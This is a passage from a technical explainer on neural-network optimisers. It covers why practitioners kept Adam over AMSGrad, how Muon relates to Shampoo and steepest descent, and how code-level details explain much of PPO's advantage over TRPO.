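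### Why practitioners kept Adam

AMSGrad guarded against a failure that few people were seeing. BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all trained successfully with settings for which Reddi and colleagues had proved that Adam can fail to converge.

AMSGrad may also have a practical drawback, because its divisor never falls. Suppose an early batch produces a gradient of 100. With β₂ = 0.999, this adds 10 to vₜ, so AMSGrad divides by at least 3.16 from then on. If later gradients settle at 0.1, Adam's divisor drops back to about 0.1, and AMSGrad's steps are about 32 times shorter than Adam's. A higher learning rate can compensate, but it has to be tuned.

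Independent comparisons gave people little reason to switch from Adam. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* compared 15 optimisers on eight problems in 53,760 training runs, with up to 75 tuning runs for each combination of optimiser, problem and learning rate schedule. These included AMSGrad and two other variants that limit Adam's effective learning rate. No optimiser dominated, and none of the newer ones beat Adam consistently. AMSGrad did badly with its default settings, while Adam with its defaults was hard to beat on several problems. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the benchmark included no transformers, the architecture used in today's language models.

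Adam usually beats SGD by a wide margin on transformers. The original theorem couldn't have explained this even if it had been correct, since SGD also has a √T regret bound. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Yushun Zhang, 2026) attributes the gap to curvature, which differs so much between blocks of a transformer's parameters that a single learning rate suits some blocks and not others. Adam adjusts for this by scaling the step for each parameter separately. On this account, the useful part of Adam is this scaling, which it inherited from AdaGrad and which helps whether or not the convergence proof is correct.

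AdamW, the variant by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter that largely replaced Adam, changed how weight decay is applied and had nothing to do with convergence. People had often added weight decay to Adam as a penalty on the loss, so Adam divided the penalty's slope by √vₜ along with the slope of the rest of the loss. AdamW instead multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, that shrinks each parameter by 0.003 percent per step. AdamW was still the baseline in October 2026, when *FlexGrad* (2026) reported a new optimiser that matched AdamW's loss on a model with 1 billion parameters.

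### Choosing the settings after the problem

In their broader result, Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which those settings fail. People who train models start with a problem and choose settings that suit it. Such settings may exist for every problem, even if no single setting works on all of them. This is the case for plain gradient descent on quadratic losses. On the loss 15x², a learning rate of 0.1 doubles the size of x at every step, while a rate of 0.05 halves it. Any fixed learning rate fails if the loss is steep enough, but people don't treat this as a reason to abandon gradient descent.

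Adam also works on the three-slope example when β₂ is set suitably. With slopes of 3, −1 and −1, raising β₂ from 0.1 to 0.9 changes Adam's net movement from +0.68η to −0.44η, which is toward the right answer.

*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version, extending the group's 2022 result. If β₂ is large enough for the problem and β₁ < √β₂, Adam converges to a point where the slope of the loss is zero, or at least gets close to one. How close it gets depends on how much the gradients differ between batches, and the gap shrinks as β₂ approaches 1. The proof doesn't assume that the loss is convex or that the gradients are bounded. It works because a large β₂ makes vₜ change slowly, so Adam divides successive gradients by nearly the same number and its average step points downhill. Zhang and colleagues also proved that with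 a small β₂, Adam can diverge to infinity on problems from the same class.

The required β₂ rises with the number of batches in the dataset, so smaller batches need a larger β₂. Experiments support this. Zhang and colleagues cite other researchers' tests on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the best β₂ was 0.999 for batch sizes of 64 and 128 but 0.95 for 2,048 and above. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) likewise used 0.95 in most runs and 0.999 for small batches.

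The theorem is more useful for deciding which way to tune β₂ than for choosing its value. It requires 1 − β₂ to be at most a constant divided by roughly n⁵, where n is the number of batches. With 1,000 batches, n⁵ is 10¹⁵, so the constant would have to be about 10¹² for the theorem to cover β₂ = 0.999. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the threshold is tight, and Adam clearly works well in practice with β₂ below it.

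Other recent proofs rely on different assumptions. *Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness* (2026) gives a convergence rate without assuming convexity or bounded gradients. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) proves that the parameters converge for a broad class of non-convex losses, which is stronger than showing that the gradient becomes small.

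### Where Adam still fails

Heilman and Mohanty (2026) strengthened the original counterexample in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. Reddi and colleagues needed larger and larger slopes as β₁ or β₂ approached 1, but Heilman and Mohanty showed that for any fixed β₁ and β₂, the slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1 make Adam fail if δ is small enough. The result also covers AdamW, RMSProp and Muon, and for Adam it holds even if the slopes arrive in random order.

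However, the failure does less harm as β₂ rises. When Adam fails, its average regret is 2δ/3 per step. Heilman and Mohanty's formulas imply that, without momentum, Adam fails only if δ is below about 0.09 when β₂ = 0.9, and below about 0.00075 when β₂ = 0.999. In the second case, Adam still goes to the wrong end, but the two ends are almost equally good and the average regret is less than 0.0005 per step.

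Adam can also become unstable close to a minimum. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026) tested it with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.93 on losses of the form xᵏ/k. The loss spiked repeatedly on the quadratic, where k = 2, but Adam converged smoothly on flatter curves with larger k. As x approaches zero, the gradients shrink, so Adam divides by a smaller number and its effective learning rate rises. The quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so the steps eventually become too long. The flatter curves lose curvature near zero, which offsets the rise. Most recipes for language models lower the learning rate during training, which helps counter this instability.

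Reddi and colleagues needed only one counterexample to refute a claim about every convex problem. The counterexample couldn't show how often Adam would fail on the problems people actually have, because they chose the settings first and then built a problem on which Adam would fail. Their analysis was still useful to practitioners because it identified β₂ as the setting that controls the failure, and they advised keeping it large. A worst-case proof is more informative about practice when the problem is fixed before the settings are chosen, as in Zhang and colleagues' proof, because it can then show which setting to change and in which direction.

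## Is Muon's success a success for theory?

Adam scales each weight separately, without using the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix. Muon, which Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed in late 2024, works on the whole matrix at once and has become a serious rival to AdamW for training large language models. Its update can be derived from AdaGrad through an earlier method called Shampoo. But Jordan and his collaborators tuned Muon in a speed contest and kept whatever made training faster, so its success can be credited partly to theory and partly to trial and error.

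### Shampoo and SOAP

Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published Shampoo in 2018 as an extension of AdaGrad, which Singer had helped to derive. The usual form of AdaGrad keeps one running sum per parameter. A fuller form keeps a sum for every pair of parameters, which for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs means a matrix with 10¹² entries. Shampoo replaces this with two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, much as K-FAC does for the Fisher matrix. If Gₜ is the gradient of the layer's weights, with one row for each output, the update is

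Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + GₜGₜᵀ

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + GₜᵀGₜ

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η Lₜ^(−1/4) Gₜ Rₜ^(−1/4)

The fourth roots come from AdaGrad's square root. L and R both add up squared gradients, so dividing by a fourth root of each amounts to dividing by one square root. In a layer with a single weight, L and R both equal Σg², so the step is g/√(Σg²), as in AdaGrad.

In 2024 a version of Shampoo won one of the two tracks of AlgoPerf, a competition to train eight kinds of model as fast as possible. It was about 28 percent faster than the baseline on average. The organisers measured elapsed time, so Shampoo won despite its extra computation. But it has been awkward to use on large language models. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) point out in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* that Shampoo needs heuristics, such as borrowing another optimiser's step length, to match Adam, and they knew of no frontier model trained with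 it.

SOAP, which Nikhil Vyas and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines Shampoo with Adam. It uses L and R to rotate the gradient into coordinates where its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. If the rotation changes nothing, SOAP is the same as AdamW.

### How Muon works

You can write any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches each direction. For example, the gradient with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) has singular values 10 and 0.1. The strong direction moves all four weights together, and the weak direction moves the two diagonal weights one way and the other two the opposite way.

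SGD moves 100 times as far in the strong direction as in the weak one. Adam without its averaging uses only the sign of each entry. All four entries are positive, so it moves every weight by the same amount and loses the weak direction completely. Muon orthogonalises the gradient, which means its update approximates UVᵀ, keeping the directions but setting every singular value to 1. Here UVᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so Muon moves equally far in both directions.

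Shampoo leads to the same update. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, switched off its accumulation, so that L is just GGᵀ and R is GᵀG. Since GGᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, its inverse fourth root is UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, and the same holds for R with V in place of U. The update becomes

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) = U Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2) Vᵀ = UVᵀ

In the example, Shampoo multiplies the singular value of 10 by 0.316 twice and the singular value of 0.1 by 3.16 twice, so both become 1.

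Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be far too slow. Muon gets close using only matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly:

1. Add the new gradient to the momentum: Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ.
2. Divide Mₜ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Call the result X.
3. Replace X with 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X, and repeat until you have done this five times.
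4. Subtract ηX from the weights.

The third step is a Newton-Schulz iteration. It leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. If the momentum has singular values of 10 and 0.1, they change as follows:

| Round | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
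| 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The values never settle at 1. Jordan's group found that training went just as well if the values ended up anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.3, so they searched for coefficients that raise small values quickly. A value that starts at 0.0001 still reaches only about 0.05 after five rounds.

The five rounds add at most 5m/B to the computation for a layer of width m and a batch of B tokens. For Llama 405B, with a width of 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, that would be about 0.5 percent. A width of 768 and a batch of only 8,192 tokens would give 47 percent, which may help explain why Muon took longer than AdamW in Akhtar and colleagues' tests on a single processor. *Gram Newton-Schulz* uses better code to do the same calculation up to twice as fast.

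### The steepest-descent explanation

Bernstein and Newhouse derived the orthogonalised update without using AdaGrad or curvature. Like Amari, they asked which step lowers the loss most for a given length, and their answer depends on how you measure length. If Δ is the step and λ sets the price of a long one, the quantity to minimise is

⟨G, Δ⟩ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

⟨G, Δ⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries of G and Δ, is the expected change in the loss. If ‖Δ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the best direction is the one gradient descent takes. If ‖Δ‖ is the largest absolute entry of Δ, the best direction uses only the signs of the gradient, like Adam without averaging. Bernstein and Newhouse showed that if ‖Δ‖ is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of Δ, the best direction is −UVᵀ.

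The spectral norm of a step is its largest singular value, so raising the others to the same level doesn't increase the norm. In the example with singular values of 10 and 0.1, this hardly matters. An orthogonalised step with a spectral norm of 1 lowers the loss by about 10 + 0.1 = 10.1, and an SGD step of the same norm lowers it by about 10.001. But if a layer's gradient has one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.1, the orthogonalised step lowers the loss by about 110, and the SGD step by only about 11. Real training looks more like the second case. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, Magakyan and colleagues found that one singular value of the momentum was often at least ten times as large as the rest.

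The spectral norm is useful because it limits how much a step can change a layer's outputs. For a linear model with squared loss and inputs of a fixed length, Bernstein and Newhouse proved that the loss after a step Δ is at most the old loss plus ⟨G, Δ⟩ plus a multiple of the squared spectral norm of Δ, where G is the gradient. The orthogonalised step minimises this bound. The proof doesn't cover networks with many layers, which need more elaborate theory.

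Muon also leaves out a factor in the derived method, which multiplies the step by the sum of the gradients' singular values across all layers, so that steps shrink as the gradients do. Muon relies on a learning rate schedule instead. Its users train the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer with AdamW. A related theory gives a reason to treat the embedding layer differently, but Jordan's group chose AdamW for the output layer simply because it worked better.

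The theory is also only one of several guides to how large Muon's steps should be in layers of different shapes. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, offers three rules for setting the step size. Suppose one layer has 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, and another has 4,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Bernstein's rule, which comes from a condition on the spectral norm, multiplies the step by √(outputs/inputs), so the first layer's step is four times as large as the second's. Jordan's rule, the default, keeps this multiplier at 1 or above, so the first layer's step is only twice as large. A rule from Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, makes the two steps equal. Moonshot's rule is convenient because it lets people reuse the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for AdamW.

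The theory has still led to some useful work since. Crawshaw (2026) addressed the complaint that Muon is fast but hard to tune. If Muon is gradient descent with a different norm, then it should be able to use a classical gradient descent rule that sets the step length from how far the loss is above its lowest possible value. Crawshaw used this idea to build a variant that is much easier to tune.

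Theory has also explained a change that Moonshot made by experiment. Some weights grew too large in long runs with Muon, and Moonshot fixed this by adding weight decay. *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* shows that Muon with weight decay solves an optimisation problem in which the singular values of the weights have an upper limit. For example, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of η, a single step shrinks a largest singular value of 10 to 10(1 − 0.1η), or 10 − η. The orthogonalised update then adds at most η, so the largest singular value stays at or below 10.

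### Who had the idea first

David Carlson and colleagues were orthogonalising gradients by 2015. They derived the method by minimising an upper bound on the loss, as Bernstein and Newhouse did later, and used it without momentum on restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues orthogonalised gradients and then applied momentum to the result, but well-tuned SGD with momentum still beat their best setup.

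Bernstein and Newhouse published their account in September 2024. In an appendix, they recommended using Newton-Schulz iterations to calculate Shampoo's update, and Bernstein had been posting about a closely related algorithm for several months. Jordan credits them with sending him the paper. Their second paper, *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, derives updates for several types of layer and notes that Muon used its methods.

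Jordan's group tuned Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. On 15 October 2024, replacing AdamW with Muon made the record run 35 percent faster. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all with Muon. The contest is good evidence because it reduces the problem of unequal tuning. AdamW takes less time per step, so anyone who could tune it to reach the target loss with as little data as Muon could have taken the record by switching back.

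The contest also settled details that the theory had left open. Jordan's group found it better to apply momentum before orthogonalising, the reverse of what Tuddenham and colleagues had done. They also got better results from treating three of the matrices in each attention layer separately instead of as one large matrix. The central idea came from theory and had been available for nine years, but it didn't produce a competitive optimiser for language models until people worked out these details by experiment.

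### How large the advantage is

In Wen and colleagues' comparison, optimisers that multiply the gradient by matrices had the largest advantage over a well-tuned AdamW. On models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters, Muon, SOAP and a related method called Kron were all about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while methods that scale each weight separately averaged less than 1.2 times. The three matrix methods have quite different update rules, so using the matrix structure at all seems to matter more than which derivation you follow.

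At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage had shrunk to about 1.1 times, which still saves about 9 percent of the data. In 2025, Moonshot reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. Wen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that Moonshot's result holds generally. They cite its study as one that chose settings by hand and kept some the same for both optimisers, which can leave AdamW badly tuned. Moonshot also tested only one ratio of data to model size, about 20 tokens per parameter. When Wen and colleagues trained at eight times that ratio, SOAP and Kron overtook Muon. The 1.1 figure comes from runs at this higher ratio.

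Batch size matters too. In another benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, two relatives of AdamW beat Muon. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Wen and colleagues think this explains most of the disagreement, because the two relatives work by averaging out noise, and small batches are noisier.

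In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (July 2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA tested much larger models and batches, with 25 to 100 million tokens per batch. Large batches let a company spread training over more processors, but they leave fewer steps for the same amount of data. A run of 1 trillion tokens has 40,000 steps with batches of 25 million and only 10,000 with batches of 100 million. AdamW got worse as the batches grew, while Muon and SOAP stayed stable and kept learning efficiently.

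The cleanest comparison in the NVIDIA study trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, with the same batch size for Muon and AdamW. Muon reached a lower training loss and had higher average scores on tests of mathematics (82.5 against 79.7) and common sense (82.4 against 81.9), but tied on coding. A 72-billion-parameter model also reached a lower loss with Muon, but that run used batches twice as large as AdamW's and increased them gradually at the start, so the optimiser wasn't the only difference. Its test results were mixed, with Muon ahead on coding (63.5 against 59.0) and behind on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The researchers didn't run SOAP at this size.

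Khona and colleagues didn't tune each optimiser separately either. They adjusted the learning rates so that the optimisers made steps of similar size, which saves a lot of computation but doesn't guarantee that each one had its best learning rate. Their results are good evidence that Muon's advantage survives in large models, but they don't show whether it keeps shrinking, because the researchers didn't calculate a speedup to compare with 1.1.

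To save time, SOAP's standard code recalculates its rotation only every ten steps or so, and it leaves out the latest gradient. This caused oscillations that died away in a model with 621 million parameters, but made training diverge in one with 8 billion. Recalculating the rotation at every step with the latest gradient fixed the problem. Shampoo's formulas had included the latest gradient from the start, so in this case the derived method worked at scale and the ad hoc shortcut failed. After a further change to how it estimates L and R, SOAP did slightly better than Muon in the 30-billion-parameter tests, though it needs much more memory.

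Muon's adoption has grown quickly since 2025, when Wen and colleagues could name only Kimi K2. By June 2026, Magakyan and colleagues had added GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. NVIDIA counts Kimi K2 and GLM-5 among the best open models. All three models come from Chinese developers that publish their training methods. It's harder to tell whether companies that keep their methods secret use Muon.

### Does Muon work for the reason the theory gives?

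If Muon works because UVᵀ is the best step under the spectral norm, you might expect updates closer to UVᵀ to work better. *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?* (Huang, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. The final loss was 3.373 with one Newton-Schulz round, 3.281 with four, and 3.282 with five. Calculating UVᵀ exactly also gave 3.281. A formula that needs ten large matrix multiplications instead of the usual fifteen did just as well, and its loss stayed within about 0.001 of the usual formula's on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

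So it helps to make the singular values roughly equal, but more precision than that makes almost no difference. This fits a theorem in Kim and Oh's *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz*, which shows that Muon converges at the same rate with a few Newton-Schulz rounds as with exact orthogonalisation, up to a constant factor that quickly approaches 1 as rounds are added. Stopping well short of equal singular values may be riskier. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) tested updates that flatten the singular values only partly, for instance by taking square roots, which would turn 10 and 0.1 into 3.16 and 0.316. Complete flattening was crucial for keeping training stable when the updates used momentum alone.

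However, Muon doesn't need to orthogonalise every direction. Magakyan and colleagues kept only the strongest directions in each update. Keeping 90 percent worked as well as ordinary Muon, and keeping half was only slightly worse. With a quarter, training needed roughly 10 to 20 percent more data, and with a tenth it was about 50 percent less efficient. The weaker directions matter, as the steepest-descent account implies, but the weakest half adds little.

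Precision may matter more in larger models. Magakyan and colleagues found that the singular values Muon has to raise get smaller as models grow. Their formulas imply that in a model 100 times larger, typical values would be about 3 times smaller in most layers but up to 80 times smaller in some of the last ones. Five rounds might no longer be enough for those layers; DeepSeek-V4 uses ten. In the NVIDIA tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, exact orthogonalisation also slightly outperformed Muon's usual approximation.

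Convolutions are a harder test for the theory. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. The kernel has four dimensions, so Muon's users flatten it into a matrix before orthogonalising it. But the flattened matrix isn't the transformation that the layer applies to the image. A 3 by 3 kernel with 8 input channels flattens into the same shape as a 1 by 1 kernel with 72 input channels, although the two layers do different things. Orthogonalising the flattened matrix therefore doesn't orthogonalise the layer, and the steepest-descent argument no longer applies.

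Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong for Convolutions, but Empirically Effective*, built a version of Muon that does orthogonalise the layer's real transformation. Networks trained with it were about as accurate as those trained with the flattened version on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. After a single pass through ImageNet, networks trained with either version exceeded 52 percent accuracy, against 30.5 percent for SGD with momentum. The researchers tried 48 combinations of settings for each version on ImageNet, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the similar results. Orthogonalising more precisely sometimes made the corrected version perform worse.

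Boissin and colleagues suggest an explanation that saves part of the theory. According to the steepest-descent argument, the best step is the one that lowers the loss most while limiting how much the layer's outputs can change. In an ordinary layer, this is the orthogonalised step. In a convolutional layer, the weights have to keep the form of a small sliding kernel, and requiring an orthogonal step as well may rule out better steps that stay within the limit. If so, the corrected version also solves the wrong problem, and a method that applied only the limit should beat both versions. Comparing that method with both would test the theory more fairly than the experiments so far.

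Flattening doesn't always work, either. Khona and colleagues found that using Muon on the one-dimensional convolutions in Mamba layers, an alternative to attention, lowered accuracy and sometimes made the calculation break down, so they trained those weights with AdamW. The steepest-descent argument doesn't cover the flattened update in either kind of convolution, so they couldn't have used it to predict which would cause trouble. Theory deserves much of the credit for the idea of orthogonalising updates and for a fast way to do it, but people still have to find out by experiment where in a network to use Muon.

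## Why did PPO replace TRPO?

In 2015, John Schulman and his colleagues published trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method based on a theorem showing how to change a policy without lowering its reward. In 2017, Schulman and other colleagues published PPO, which kept the aim of making small, safe changes but dropped most of the mathematics. PPO largely displaced TRPO, and people usually credited its new objective. Later experiments suggested that much of PPO's advantage came from details in its code.

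### The natural gradient for policies

*A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) applied the natural gradient to reinforcement learning, averaging the Fisher matrix over the states the policy visits.

Suppose a policy stores a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula. In some state, it takes actions A, B and C with probabilities of 1, 49 and 50 percent, and their advantages are 9, 1 and −1.16. The ordinary gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, so it raises B's score by 0.49 and A's by only 0.09, although A is much better. The natural gradient raises A's score by 9 and B's by 1. Kakade proved that for policies of this form, a large enough natural gradient step leads to the action with the highest estimated value, while an ordinary step is only guaranteed to lead to a better-than-average action.

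In a problem with two states, the ordinary gradient took about 10 million times as long as the natural gradient to find the best policy. The policy trained with the ordinary gradient learned mostly about the state it already visited most, and the share of time it spent in the other state fell from 20 percent to about one in 10 million. The natural gradient also did far better at Tetris, though on a smaller board the ordinary gradient eventually caught up.

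Kakade's derivation gives the direction of a step but not its length. He suggested a line search, which tries different lengths along the same direction, and TRPO later used one.

### A bound that guarantees improvement

Let η be a policy's expected total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is often 0.99. You can estimate η for a new policy from the old policy's experience:

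L(new) = η(old) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A(s, a)

ρ(s) is the discounted number of times the old policy visits state s, π_new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a there, and A(s, a) is that action's advantage under the old policy. The estimate is imperfect because the new policy will visit different states. If the two policies choose differently with probability α at each step, the estimate accounts correctly for the first different choice but not for later ones. The error therefore grows roughly with α², the chance of two different choices.

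Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a lower bound on the new policy's reward. Their bound covered only mixtures, which follow the old policy most of the time and a greedier one the rest of the time. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended it to any pair of policies by measuring the change with KL divergence:

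η(new) ≥ L(new) − C · maxₛ KL(old, new)

C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

A_max is the size of the largest advantage, and the KL term is the largest divergence in any state. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals η(old). Choosing the policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore can't lower the reward, provided the advantages are exact.

Following the guarantee leads to very small updates. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or 39,600. Suppose a model faces the same choice at every step, between a good action with an advantage of 1 and a bad one with an advantage of −1, and picks each half of the time. If it raises the probability of the good action by x, the estimated gain is 200x and the penalty is about 79,200x². The guaranteed gain is largest when x is 0.00126, which raises the good action's probability from 0.5 to 0.50126. That gain is about 0.13, while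 always taking the good action would gain 100.

### What TRPO does in practice

The penalty in TRPO's theory made the steps too small to be useful, so Schulman and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the KL divergence, usually 0.01. They limited the average divergence over states instead of the largest, which was too hard to calculate. The average can be small even if the policy changes a lot in a few states. For example, if the divergence is 1 in one state out of 100 and zero in the rest, the average is only 0.01.

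Each TRPO update then works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate the advantages of the actions it took.
2. Approximate the KL divergence by a quadratic function, which makes the best direction the natural gradient.
3. Find this direction with about ten rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which avoids storing or inverting the Fisher matrix.
4. Take the longest step that the approximation allows, and shorten it until the estimated reward improves and the measured divergence is within the limit.

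In the two-action example, a divergence of 0.01 lets the good action's probability rise to 0.570, more than 50 times as far as the theorem recommends. The estimated gain is about 14, but the penalty in the bound is 396, so the theorem guarantees only that total reward won't fall by more than 382. That guarantee is useless, because even always taking the bad action would lower total reward by only 100.

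*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a bound for the average divergence that TRPO actually limits. The bound caps how much worse a policy can become in one update but doesn't guarantee that the policy improves. Researchers still sometimes credit TRPO with guaranteeing improvement. *ICR-RL* (2025) uses TRPO as a baseline, with the same discount and KL limit as in the example, and gives TRPO's theoretical guarantees of steady improvement as a reason.

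The derivation did lead to a useful method. Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with Kakade's natural gradient, for which they tried a range of fixed step sizes. Both solved the easier tasks, but only TRPO taught simulated robots to hop and walk forward. Without the line search, an occasional large step ruined the policy. On the one task where they could calculate the largest divergence, balancing a pole on a cart, limiting the average divergence instead worked about as well and learned slightly faster. These results support limiting how far a policy moves, but they can't confirm the theoretical guarantee, because it no longer applied.

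### Why clipping doesn't enforce a limit

PPO tries to keep the policy close to its old version using only ordinary gradients. Let r be the probability ratio, which is the new policy's probability for an action divided by the old policy's. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising the average over sampled actions of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

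With the usual ε of 0.2, the clip function raises any ratio below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any ratio above 1.2 to 1.2. For an action with an advantage of 2, the objective is 2.2 at a ratio of 1.1 and 2.4 at a ratio of 1.2, but it is still 2.4 at a ratio of 1.5, so raising the action's probability further doesn't increase the objective. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values matters when the policy has changed in the wrong direction. If the advantage is −2 and the ratio has risen to 1.5, the objective is the unclipped −3 rather than the clipped −2.4, so the gradient still pushes the ratio back down.

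PPO's clipping removes the incentive for a large policy change but doesn't prevent one. The ratios of new to old action probabilities all equal 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first step, however large it is. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, its only parameter is the log-odds, and it has sampled an action with a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient ascent takes five steps and stops at a ratio of 1.24, just past the clipping limit. With a learning rate of 1, the first step takes the ratio to 1.46. The gradient for that action is then zero, so further steps don't bring the ratio back down.

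Updates for other actions can also push a ratio out of range. A network uses the same parameters in many states, so a step that raises one action's probability changes others, including some whose own gradients are already zero. Tomar, Shani and colleagues concluded in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) that clipping makes ratios less likely to leave the range but doesn't prevent it.

The 2017 experiments nevertheless seemed to favour clipping strongly. Schulman's group trained policies on seven simulated control tasks for a million steps each, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 at its best setting. A KL penalty, which is closer to what the theorem recommends, reached 0.74 when they adjusted its strength during training and 0.72 when they didn't. With neither, the average was −0.39. PPO also beat TRPO on nearly all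 the tasks. But the group varied only the clipping and penalty settings, and kept the others, including the learning rate, the same for every variant.

### Nine changes in the code

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine code-level optimisations, separate from the objective, in the standard PPO program. The PPO paper barely described these changes to the training procedure or left them out, and the TRPO program used for comparison lacked them. Four scale or clip the rewards and observations. Two clip the gradient and the updates to the value network, which predicts future reward and helps to estimate advantages. The other three are a special way of setting the initial weights, tanh activations, and a learning rate that falls during training.

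Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test all 16 combinations of four of the nine code-level optimisations: value clipping, reward scaling, initialisation and the falling learning rate. They chose the learning rate separately for each combination. All but value clipping had a clear effect, and PPO needed those three to reach its best scores.

They then compared the PPO and TRPO update rules with and without the extras on three simulated robots, training at least 80 agents for each estimate:

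| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO without extras | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extras | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO with extras but no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

The usual comparison is between the first and third rows, where PPO outscores TRPO on all three robots. Most of that lead comes from the extras. On Hopper, PPO leads by 470 points, but 371 of those disappear when its extras are removed. On Humanoid, the extras account for 132 of the 220 points. On Walker2d, PPO without the extras scores slightly below TRPO.

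The extras also helped TRPO, most of all on Humanoid, where they raised its score by 76 percent and put it well ahead of PPO. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the choice between the two update rules made little difference when both methods had the extras or neither did. That fits the results on Hopper, but on the other two robots the gaps with extras were larger than the statistical uncertainty. PPO scored higher on Walker2d and TRPO on Humanoid, so a fairer conclusion is that neither rule was consistently better.

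The tuning wasn't quite equal. Engstrom and colleagues searched for good settings for every method, but they used the standard extras for PPO and searched over different versions of them for TRPO. They also added a schedule for TRPO's KL limit, to match PPO's falling learning rate. TRPO's lead on Humanoid may be partly due to these differences, but they can't explain why PPO's score fell on all three robots without the extras.

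PPO with only the extras beat PPO with only clipping on every robot, even though clipping was supposed to be PPO's main innovation. The unclipped version came close to full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, though it was clearly worse on Walker2d. These results seem to contradict the unclipped version's score of −0.39 in the 2017 paper, but learning rates probably explain much of the difference. The best learning rates without clipping were 5 to 7.5 times lower than those for full PPO. Small steps can largely substitute for clipping, and the 2017 comparison didn't allow the unclipped version to take smaller steps. Clipping is still useful because it makes higher learning rates usable, even if it isn't essential for a high score.

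Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far each policy moved between updates. PPO's largest ratios regularly exceeded 1.2, with or without the extras, but the average KL divergence stayed about as small as TRPO's limit required. This is possible because a rare action can have a huge ratio and hardly affect the divergence. If a state has two actions and the probability of one rises from 0.001 to 0.01, that action's ratio is 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.007.

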